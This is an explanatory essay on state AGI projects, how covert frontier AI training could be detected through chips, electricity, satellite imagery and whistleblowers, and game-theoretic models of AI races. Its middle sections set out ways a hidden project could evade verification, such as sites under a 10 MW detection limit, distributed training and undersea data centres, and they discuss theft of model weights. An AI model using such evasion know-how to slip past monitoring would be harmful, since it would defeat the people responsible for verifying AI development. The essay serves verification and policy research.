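In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would still do much of the work under multi-year government contracts, and the government would give their supplies the highest national-security priority.

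The commission made the recommendation because it feared that China would get there first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was in such a race. The commission cannot spend money or start programmes itself, and Congress has not publicly funded the one the commission recommended.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. This was a forecast rather than a recommendation. He thought that a startup could not safely control superintelligence, and that officials would step in once they understood its military importance and how easily China could steal it. He imagined the core researchers moving to a secure site and the government working with their companies much as the Pentagon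 works with weapons manufacturers, rather than literally nationalising them.

His forecast still has time to come true. The Pentagon contracts and the Super Intelligence Force are steps towards closer cooperation, but neither transfers research to the government. A voluntary accord that lets companies choose their own auditors falls far short of the project he described.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined what such a project would require. Gladstone's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, interviewed national-security officials, data-centre operators and people from AI companies, and visited a large technology company's data centre with a former special forces officer. They concluded that existing facilities were not secure enough to protect a project of this importance from a determined state.

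The Harrises heard of one case of attackers stealing intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. They also described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the company had left a known security weakness unfixed for months. Readers cannot check the most alarming claims, because many of the sources were anonymous and the Harrises removed the details of the $20,000 attack to prevent copying. Their broader point about security is easier to accept, because METR and others have also warned that thieves could steal model weights.

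A common objection to all these proposals is that AI has too many uses for a government to keep it to itself, as it once did with the atomic bomb. The material for an atomic bomb had few other uses in 1942, and the army was the only customer. AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses, and those sales help pay for the next model. If the government moved the whole industry into a secret project, it would have to replace that money, and hospitals, banks and software companies would lose a tool they already use. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the economy, which a secret project would make harder.

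This is a strong objection to making the whole industry secret, but a government could instead classify only the newest model and the methods behind it while companies went on selling older ones. Aschenbrenner's version is close to this, and it would lose much less income.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a national project would alarm China, which might respond with espionage or sabotage instead of waiting for America to win. This objection applies even to a small project if China finds out about it.

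### Whether a state could be years ahead

Governments have occasionally made important discoveries years before anyone else and kept them secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented essentially the same system in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

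Cocks needed only mathematics, but a frontier AI system needs an enormous amount of computing, and the companies that provide it now spend more than governments do on secret work. According to the Financial Times, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026. The following table compares this with the published American budget requests for the 2026 financial year and with China's official defence budget for 2025.

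| Spending | Approximate amount | Share of the four companies' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $725 billion | 100% |
| All American intelligence, civilian and military | $115 billion | 16% |
| All Pentagon research, development and testing | $179 billion | 25% |
| China's whole official defence budget | $245 billion | 34% |

The two American budgets overlap, and together they come to only about 40% of what the four companies planned to spend. They also have to pay for satellites, spies, aircraft and missiles. China probably spends more on its military than it officially reports, and it does not publish an intelligence budget.

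The comparison has limits, because the companies spend much of this money on serving customers, and Amazon's spending also includes warehouses. A secret project would need only enough computing to train and use its own models. Published estimates for a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, which is very large by 2026 standards, range from about $35 billion to $60 billion, including chips. Spread over four years, this would be $9 billion to $15 billion a year, or roughly 8% to 13% of the American intelligence budget. Hiding that much spending would be difficult, but a determined government could probably do it.

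So the budgets do not rule out one secret frontier-sized data centre, but they make it hard to believe that a state is years ahead. A single data centre would at best put it level with companies that have several. To be years ahead, it would also need much better methods.

A state would struggle to get better chips than AI companies have. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. The American government could buy chips through contractors, but they would be the same ones everyone else buys. China has more difficulty, since export controls restrict what it can buy and its own factories cannot yet match TSMC's.

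Governments are also at a disadvantage in hiring. Press reports in 2025 said a few AI researchers had been offered more than $100 million over several years, while most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year. Some researchers would accept less out of patriotism, and a contractor could pay them more than the civil service does. Security clearances are also a problem. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them would have trouble getting cleared for a secret American project.

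Intelligence agencies have data that companies lack, such as intercepted messages and satellite images. This could make a government's model much better at analysing intelligence. It would help less with general ability, which has recently improved largely through training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies can also learn from how millions of customers use their models. A state could therefore be secretly ahead in a narrow field, such as codebreaking or finding flaws in an enemy's software, without having a generally more capable system.

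Even in codebreaking, governments now have to pay attention to what companies find. At the December meeting, the White House and the companies discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, and repeated the government's assessment that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". An intelligence agency may have made the same discoveries earlier, and if so, it would have had good reason to keep them secret.

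A secret government lead of several years in general AI is therefore unlikely, though this judgement rests on indirect evidence. It could be wrong mainly if a government team has found a method that needs far less computing power than the companies use. Outsiders couldn't rule that out. But thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for such methods, so it would be surprising if a small government team had found one that they had all missed for years.

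### Building a system or taking one from a company

Instead of training its own frontier model, a government could get a company's model by contract or legal order, train it further on secret data and remove its refusals. This would cost a small fraction of what the original training did, so none of the budget figures are evidence against it. The result might be better than the public version for military purposes, or the government might get early access to a model that the company had not released.

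A government could also steal an advanced model. The weights of a large model fit on a few ordinary storage drives, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. The security weaknesses that Gladstone reported make theft by a capable intelligence service plausible. But the thief would soon fall behind the company that built the model without further thefts or a strong research team. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model stolen a year ago would manage tasks only an eighth as long as the company's newest model can.

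China's military can use strong AI models without stealing them or training its own in secret, because Chinese companies publish the weights of theirs. Reuters found in 2025 that a number of Chinese military procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

The evidence suggests that a state is much more likely to join or direct a company's closed project than to build a frontier system of its own. Companies already have the chips, staff and experience, and the Pentagon already pays them to adapt their models for secret use. Even the commission that called for a new Manhattan Project wanted the government to give companies contracts. China's chip effort also fits this pattern. Reuters reported that Huawei, a private company, was coordinating the work of other companies and state research institutes.

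A government can join a company's project without directing it. The Pentagon is a large customer with unusual requirements, but there is no public evidence that it decides which frontier models a company trains or who may know about them. When Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon cut the company off and bought from its competitors. It did not take control of Anthropic's models, and the company was able to challenge the government in court.

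Closer government control could be hard for outsiders to recognise. A company working under a classified contract would buy chips, hire researchers and build data centres much as before, and it could keep selling older models to the public. Its secrecy would not seem unusual either, since frontier developers already keep unreleased models and redact reports about them for commercial reasons.

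## How a hidden project can be found

A large AI project needs researchers, chips, electricity and buildings, which outsiders can sometimes observe even when they can't observe the model. Hundreds of staff and a new power plant are hard to hide, but three researchers with eight chips could work unnoticed for years unless one of them told someone about it.

Most research on finding hidden projects is about how governments could check one another's compliance with a future agreement to limit AI. No such agreement was in force in December 2026, so nobody had the inspection powers that many of the proposed methods rely on. Intelligence agencies, journalists and researchers with satellite images can still use some of these methods.

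### The size of a frontier training run

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing. Suppose it also draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. Then 100,000 such chips would draw 130 megawatts (MW). In a 90-day run, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

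Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 6,400 chips drawing 8 MW. The estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 160,000 chips drawing 210 MW, roughly the average consumption of 175,000 American homes.

Better algorithms shrink these figures because they let later developers reach the same capability with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). The last two rows of the table apply the 8-month figure to Grok 4.

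| Training run | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 8 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 210 MW |
| Equal to Grok 4, with two years of better algorithms | 6 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 | 26 MW |
| Equal to Grok 4, with four years of better algorithms | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 | 3 MW |

Better algorithms make it easier each year to hide a project that aims only to match an existing model. They help less if the project aims to be ahead of everyone else, because its competitors use better algorithms too and are buying more chips.

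Experiments and internal use make a project larger than its final training run. If experiments take twice as much computing as a training run the size of Grok 4's, the whole project needs either 480,000 chips for 90 days or 160,000 chips for 270 days. The second option is harder to spot, but gives outsiders three times as long to notice it. If the developers built the model to do research, they would probably want to keep using all those chips to run copies of it after training.

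Individual research ideas can take very little computing to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two strong models with public weights. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than eight H100s' worth of computing, or around 10²¹ operations. At the speed assumed above, eight chips would perform that many operations in under four days, drawing about as much power as a home electric-car charger. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small. He adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a team trying to push the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

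### People

Of the 28 methods in his catalogue, Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. Building a frontier model involves many people who could talk. Developers publicly named 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, according to the count in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres, and the GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft, which supplied the computing.

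The Manhattan Project employed more than 120,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of whom knew only their own tasks. It cost about $2 billion, which the army hid under vague headings in its budget. In 1944 a few congressional leaders learned what the money was for, but most of Congress voted for it without knowing. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, asked about the project in 1943 and dropped the matter when the secretary of war asked him to. He learned the details only after becoming president in April 1945.

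Soviet intelligence had sources inside the project and knew much more than Congress, which had trusted officials to tell it what it needed to know. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working on the British bomb project, began passing information to the Soviet Union in 1941. He moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, in 1944 and continued to spy there. A foreign government might similarly read a secret AI project's reports while the legislature of the project's own country is unaware of it.

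A project is more likely to leak the more people know about it, but even one with hundreds of staff may stay secret. If each insider had a 0.5% chance a year of revealing the project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders would do so within two years would be about 95%. With 30 insiders, it would be about 26%. But the 0.5% is invented, and the true figure could be far lower in a country that watches its scientists closely and punishes them severely for talking.

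Biopreparat is an example of how much lower it could be. The Soviet Union set up this organisation in the early 1970s, ostensibly to make medicines and vaccines. It secretly developed biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised to give up in a 1972 treaty. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put its eventual staff at about 30,000.

Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the West its first detailed account of the organization after he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials then knew what to look for, but they still met with denials and evasion when they toured Biopreparat sites in January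 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more.

If Biopreparat had an average of 15,000 staff over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, they worked 225,000 person-years before anyone gave the West a detailed account of the program. At that rate of exposure, a project with 300 insiders would have about a 0.3% chance of being exposed in two years. This comparison is crude, since many of the staff did not know the real purpose of their work and earlier informants may remain secret. Still, it shows that we can't judge from head count alone whether a secret will last.

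Scher suggests that governments encourage whistleblowers by offering them anonymity, money and asylum that extends to their families. He points to an American programme for reporting financial crimes, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers separately and look for inconsistencies. Lie detectors would be of limited help because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

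Currently, an employee of a closed project may have no crime to report. Scher guesses that if an agreement made some AI research illegal, the total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Under such a ban, a covert project would have more trouble recruiting, and the people it approached would have better reasons to report it.

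AI systems could make a hidden project harder to find by replacing people who might talk about it. Scher points out that most AI research now requires both human experts and chips, but that with sufficiently capable AI systems it would require only chips. Baker and colleagues expect projects to keep some human leaders and maintenance staff. Even so, a project would have far fewer people to vet and watch, and a technician who replaces cables may not know what the computers are doing.

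### Missing publications

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who was serving in the air force, visited a library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his work on uranium. He found no response and noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. American physicists had begun withholding such papers in 1940. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

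Flyorov was right, but spies had already told the Soviet government about British atomic research in 1941, and historians disagree about how much his letter mattered. He needed no secret source, and anyone who knew the field and could read the journals might have made the same inference.

This worked because physicists had been publishing openly about fission until shortly before. AI companies already withhold much of their research, so another unpublished method would hardly stand out. A careful project could also keep publishing harmless papers under its researchers' names. A more informative sign would be several specialists in one subject who stopped publishing and left their jobs at about the same time without saying where they were going.

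Even from a suspicious silence, outsiders can learn little about how well the hidden work is going. Allied scientists knew that Germany had secret nuclear research, and they feared a German bomb that was never close to completion.

### Chip purchases

Chips are easier to trace than ideas because so few companies can make the best ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These companies, their customers and the officials who enforce export controls can each see part of the trade. Intelligence agencies can also follow payments and look for companies that buy or rent more chips than their business seems to need.

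*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of these could also be traced, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

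A million chips would be enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. They are probably spread among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, so the figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Even so, the figure means chip records cannot currently rule out a secret frontier project.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas hidden data centres may be hard to detect and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check random samples of chips to track them from the factory until they are destroyed.

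Suppose somebody secretly moved 160,000 of the 20.2 million chips listed in a complete register, or about 0.8%. If inspectors chose 600 chips at random and asked to see them, they would have about a 99% chance of choosing at least one that was missing. If only 6,400 chips were missing, they would have to check about 14,500 for the same chance.

Random sampling can't find chips that were never on the register, so smuggling and old stock are the main weaknesses. A country might set chips aside before an agreement begins, or buy them through front companies. It might also make its own chips, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be so large and complex. If the reported Chinese effort to build an extreme ultraviolet machine succeeds, foreign suppliers will have less information about China's chips.

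### Electricity

A data centre training a model draws a large and steady amount of power, unlike an office, which uses much less after people go home. The power company can see this in its records, and so can any government with access to them. A foreign government would need the host country's cooperation or a spy to get those records.

The records can only identify suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Other businesses also use power steadily. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, including sites of up to 500 MW. A training run the size of Grok 4's could pass for one of the larger mines to someone who had only the electricity bill.

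A project can avoid the grid by generating its own power, as some commercial data centres already do. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes four data centres with their own power supplies and a combined capacity of 2,000 MW, all built within 18 months. The companies behind them mostly wanted to avoid a long wait for a grid connection. But generators are not easy to hide. Satellite images that Cleanview commissioned show nearly 60 gas turbines at xAI's two sites near Memphis.

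The simplest solution for a state that controls its own electricity supply is to keep its electricity records secret. It would then have to worry mainly about overhead surveillance by other countries.

### Buildings and heat

During the Second World War, the United States built whole towns for the Manhattan Project in remote areas, and its enemies had no satellites to find them. Today, anyone can buy detailed satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how researchers used such images and building permits to check the capacity and follow the construction of 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States.

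Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and large cooling equipment is the clearest sign of what a building contains. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Such equipment would look odd on a building that size, since only about 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s could pass for that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

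The estimated limit of reliable satellite detection is about 10 MW. This estimate rests on one analysis, in which Clymer trained a computer program to recognise data centres from above. The program found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four is very few, and an intelligence agency may have better methods. If the limit is right, a training run the size of GPT-4's could escape detection, but one the size of Grok 4's would be more than 20 times too large. After four years of better algorithms, a project could match Grok 4's capabilities and stay well below the limit.

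Publicly available maps of data centers are far from complete. Epoch's map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch had concentrated on large sites that were easy to verify, and local rules on publishing construction documents vary, so the owners of the rest were not necessarily hiding it.

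These figures also depend on nobody trying to hide the building. A state could put a data centre in a mine, or inside a factory that already had large cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult. Aircraft could take closer pictures, but a state can refuse to let them fly over its territory.

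### Data centres under the sea

A data centre on the seabed would be invisible to ordinary cameras and would have plenty of cold water for cooling. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could secretly train a frontier model there with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They concluded that it was possible but would be slow and expensive, and that a state would have easier ways to hide.

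By one estimate, the project would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 steel capsules, covering up to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing underwater data centres are much smaller. Microsoft's best-known experiment, which ended in 2020, had one capsule with 864 servers and drew 240 kW.

The heat would probably not reveal the site. In an extreme case, a current of 0.17 metres a second would dilute 200 MW of heat enough to limit surface warming to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's normal variation. Water moves faster than that in many coastal areas. A lake or sheltered bay would be a poor choice because its surface could warm by 0.7°C to 2.4°C.

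Electrical transformers hum, and the sound carries underwater. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the site's hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. To get that close, a foreign navy would probably have to enter the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Even then, it might not be able to identify the source, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.

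Repairs would be the worst problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run with 100,000 H100s would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs require a person to clean or reconnect a cable, which is very difficult inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The state could install a lot of spare equipment, or keep sending ships to raise the capsules, but satellites might notice the ships.

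Satellites would be most likely to detect an underwater site during its construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large site would need. Analysts already track such ships by their radio signals and look for ones that have stopped transmitting. Shipyards that can make large pressure-resistant hulls are also few and well known. However, an agreement signed after the site was finished would come too late for this kind of surveillance.

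Teague and colleagues think underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely hiding places. Trucks could deliver the chips in ordinary shipments, and technicians could come in every day to make repairs.

### Network traffic

Network monitoring reveals little about a project housed in a single building. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but that traffic stays inside the building. Staff can bring the training data in on storage drives and carry the finished model out the same way. An intelligence agency would do better to break into the project's computers and read its messages, but it can do this only if the computers have some connection to the outside world.

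Splitting the work among several sites creates more outside traffic but makes each building less conspicuous. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. The 160,000 chips needed for a run the size of Grok 4's could then occupy 32 sites, each drawing about 6.5 MW, which is below the 10 MW satellite limit.

These sites would have to send one another updates to the model. A full update to a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would be two terabytes. Sending one every hour would take a steady 4.4 gigabits a second, which a single commercial fibre line can carry. An internet provider would see the volume and the destinations, but encryption would hide the contents, and the traffic could pass for a company backing up its files. A state could also use its own cables. It is uncertain how well training would work at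 this scale with such infrequent updates, so this plan might take extra time and chips.

Spreading a hidden project across many sites would also involve many more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an evader who keeps every group of chips small enough to escape a strict limit. The evader would need tens of thousands of separate installations, with technicians to visit each one, and hiding the purchases would require far more financial deception. Thirty-two larger sites would be easier to run, but neighbours, electricians and suppliers at each one might still become curious.

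### Why hiding from one method can expose a project to another

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, inspections of suspicious sites and public information as supplementary methods, because a determined state could get around any of them. They see value in using several at once. For instance, a state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, whose employees could talk. Generating electricity on site keeps suspicious power use out of the power company's records but adds turbines that satellites can photograph.

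This makes a project the size of Grok 4's difficult to hide from a capable intelligence agency, particularly during construction. The agency could combine clues from several sources. An unexplained purchase of cooling equipment, for example, might lead it to look more closely at a building and then to look for somebody who worked there. But the project's opponents would have to notice the first clue, and an agency that found the project might keep its discovery secret, so the public could remain as unaware of it as most of Congress was of the Manhattan Project.

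Smaller projects are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of enforcing an agreement into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computing power. Scher also considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since a team could use them to test ideas and to run AIs that do research.

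He suggests that inspectors could limit the damage by checking the code for training runs at large sites for methods that nobody had published or declared. A covert team might discover a better training method in a small hidden data centre and then want to use it in a much larger, monitored one. Code review would not catch a team that did everything in secret, but it would keep the team from scaling up its discovery on most of the world's chips.

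### Known buildings and unknown models

Finding a building full of AI chips doesn't reveal which models the chips are training. This is a serious limitation for detecting secret projects at companies, whose data centres are mostly in plain view. A company with a million chips could use 160,000 of them for a secret model over 90 days, and the building would look the same from above as if those chips were running models for customers. Its electricity bill would probably look normal too.

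Baker and colleagues therefore separate the search for undeclared data centres from the search for undeclared work in known ones. To find undeclared work, they propose attaching power meters to the chips and recording samples of the data that passes between them. Inspectors could then check whether the company's declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. Much of this technology still needs development, and nobody could install it without access to the site.

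Scher suggests that an unexplained jump in the abilities of released models could be a sign of prohibited research, but inspectors would see it only if the developer released something or gave them early access. A developer that used its best system only for internal research could delay the visible effects for a long time. In that case, insiders are the most likely source of a warning, because they know about the model as well as the building.

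An unpublished safety solution might give outsiders even less to look for. Some safety research needs large models and many chips, but a developer could test a method during its ordinary training runs without changing its building or electricity use. Theoretical work may need only a few people and some computers. Outsiders knew about MIRI's private alignment research because MIRI announced it. Satellites and chip records would not have revealed it.

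## How knowing a rival's progress changes the risk of a race

Rivals have much the same trouble as other outsiders in finding out what a closed project has achieved. A developer that can't see its competitors' progress has to guess how close they are to finishing, and learning the truth might make it more or less careful. If it learned that its nearest competitor was years behind, it could slow down without losing its lead, but if the competitor was only a week behind, it might skip safety tests to stay ahead.

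*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, developed at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Its most surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when the competitors know more. The model supports secrecy, but only under some conditions.

### The model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

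For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4, so it wins the race and then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with carelessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which would rarely change the result if capabilities ranged from 0 to 10 but nearly always would if they ranged from 0 to 0.1.

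A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

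If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to that team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so its expected gain is es × ε/μ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

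When information is private, so that each team knows only its own capability, x, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it will seldom face the consequences of its low safety. The chance that all the other teams are weaker is (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the team's expected loss from lowering safety by ε is ε(x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The gain depends on how many rivals the team can overtake. Stronger teams choose more safety, so teams' scores are closer together than their capabilities. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, adding ε to a score overtakes rivals across a capability range of ε/(1 − s′). The gain is therefore es × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹ × ε/(1 − s′). Setting this equal to the loss from cutting safety and simplifying gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′). The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

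When information is public, every team knows every team's capability, and only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by reducing its own safety below s − Δ. That win would be worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while a win by the leader would be worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is higher than 1.

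Two pairs of teams show why publishing capabilities can help or harm. In this table, e = 1 and μ = 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Leader's safety with private information | Leader's safety with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Disclosure raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 90% for the closely matched pair. It lowers the risk from 40% to zero for the unequal pair, because the leader can see that its rival is too far behind to threaten it.

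### The risk in two cases

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall risk by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the no-information formula gives a safety level of 1 and therefore no risk. With private information, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With public information, the average lead is 2/3, but any lead above 1 adds no further safety because safety can't exceed 1. The leader's safety therefore averages about 0.58, and the risk is 42%.

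With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the teams are less hostile but carelessness matters much more. All three risks rise, and public information becomes safer than private information.

| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity raises safety more when capabilities are public. With two teams, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety for any given lead, up to the maximum. When capabilities are private, the same reduction raises safety by a third, from x/2 to x/1.5.

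A higher μ favours private information. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too, whereas when they are public, it takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information.

For two teams with an enmity of 1, public information is never safer than private information. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer when μ is below about 1.67, and at 0.2, it is safer when μ is below about 2.5.

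Unless the risk is already zero, adding teams increases it when capabilities are public or when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, but at μ = 0.5 it raises the risk from 78% to 86%.

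### Why the model doesn't generally favour secrecy

Of the three assumptions, no information is the safest, but it requires each company to be ignorant of its own abilities as well as its rivals'. Secrecy between rivals leads to the private-information case instead, because a company that hides its test results from competitors still knows them itself.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to that state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In 2026, frontier developers still don't know exactly what AGI would require, but they learn a good deal about their own models' capabilities by testing them constantly.

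The useful comparison is therefore between private and public information, and the paper doesn't favor either in all cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private when enmity is higher or capability matters more. They add that secrecy can interfere with the trust teams may need to reach an agreement.

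It is hard to say which description fits AI companies, because nobody has measured enmity or μ for them. If the disaster would kill everyone, an enmity of 1 means that a company would as soon have everyone die as see a competitor succeed safely. Few executives would agree with that, so enmity between companies is probably well below 1, which favours disclosure. But chips and skilled researchers may matter much more than skipped tests, which would make μ high and favour secrecy.

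### When luck decides part of the race

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. This gives closely matched rivals a very strong incentive to drop precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this rule so that the team with the lower score can win by luck.

Their model has two countries. If one country's score is d higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's "decisiveness". At m = 0 each country has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the race becomes Armstrong's, in which the country with the higher score is certain to win.

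| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 6 | 65% | 95% |
| 20 | 88% | More than 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

When luck decides nearly everything, neither country gains much by cutting safety, so both take full precautions whatever they know. As capability matters more relative to luck, the risk usually rises. While luck still matters a lot, the risk is highest when capabilities are private, because a country that is hopelessly behind doesn't know it and keeps cutting corners. If capabilities were public, that country would see little point in cutting corners, and closely matched countries would have only a weak reason to race.

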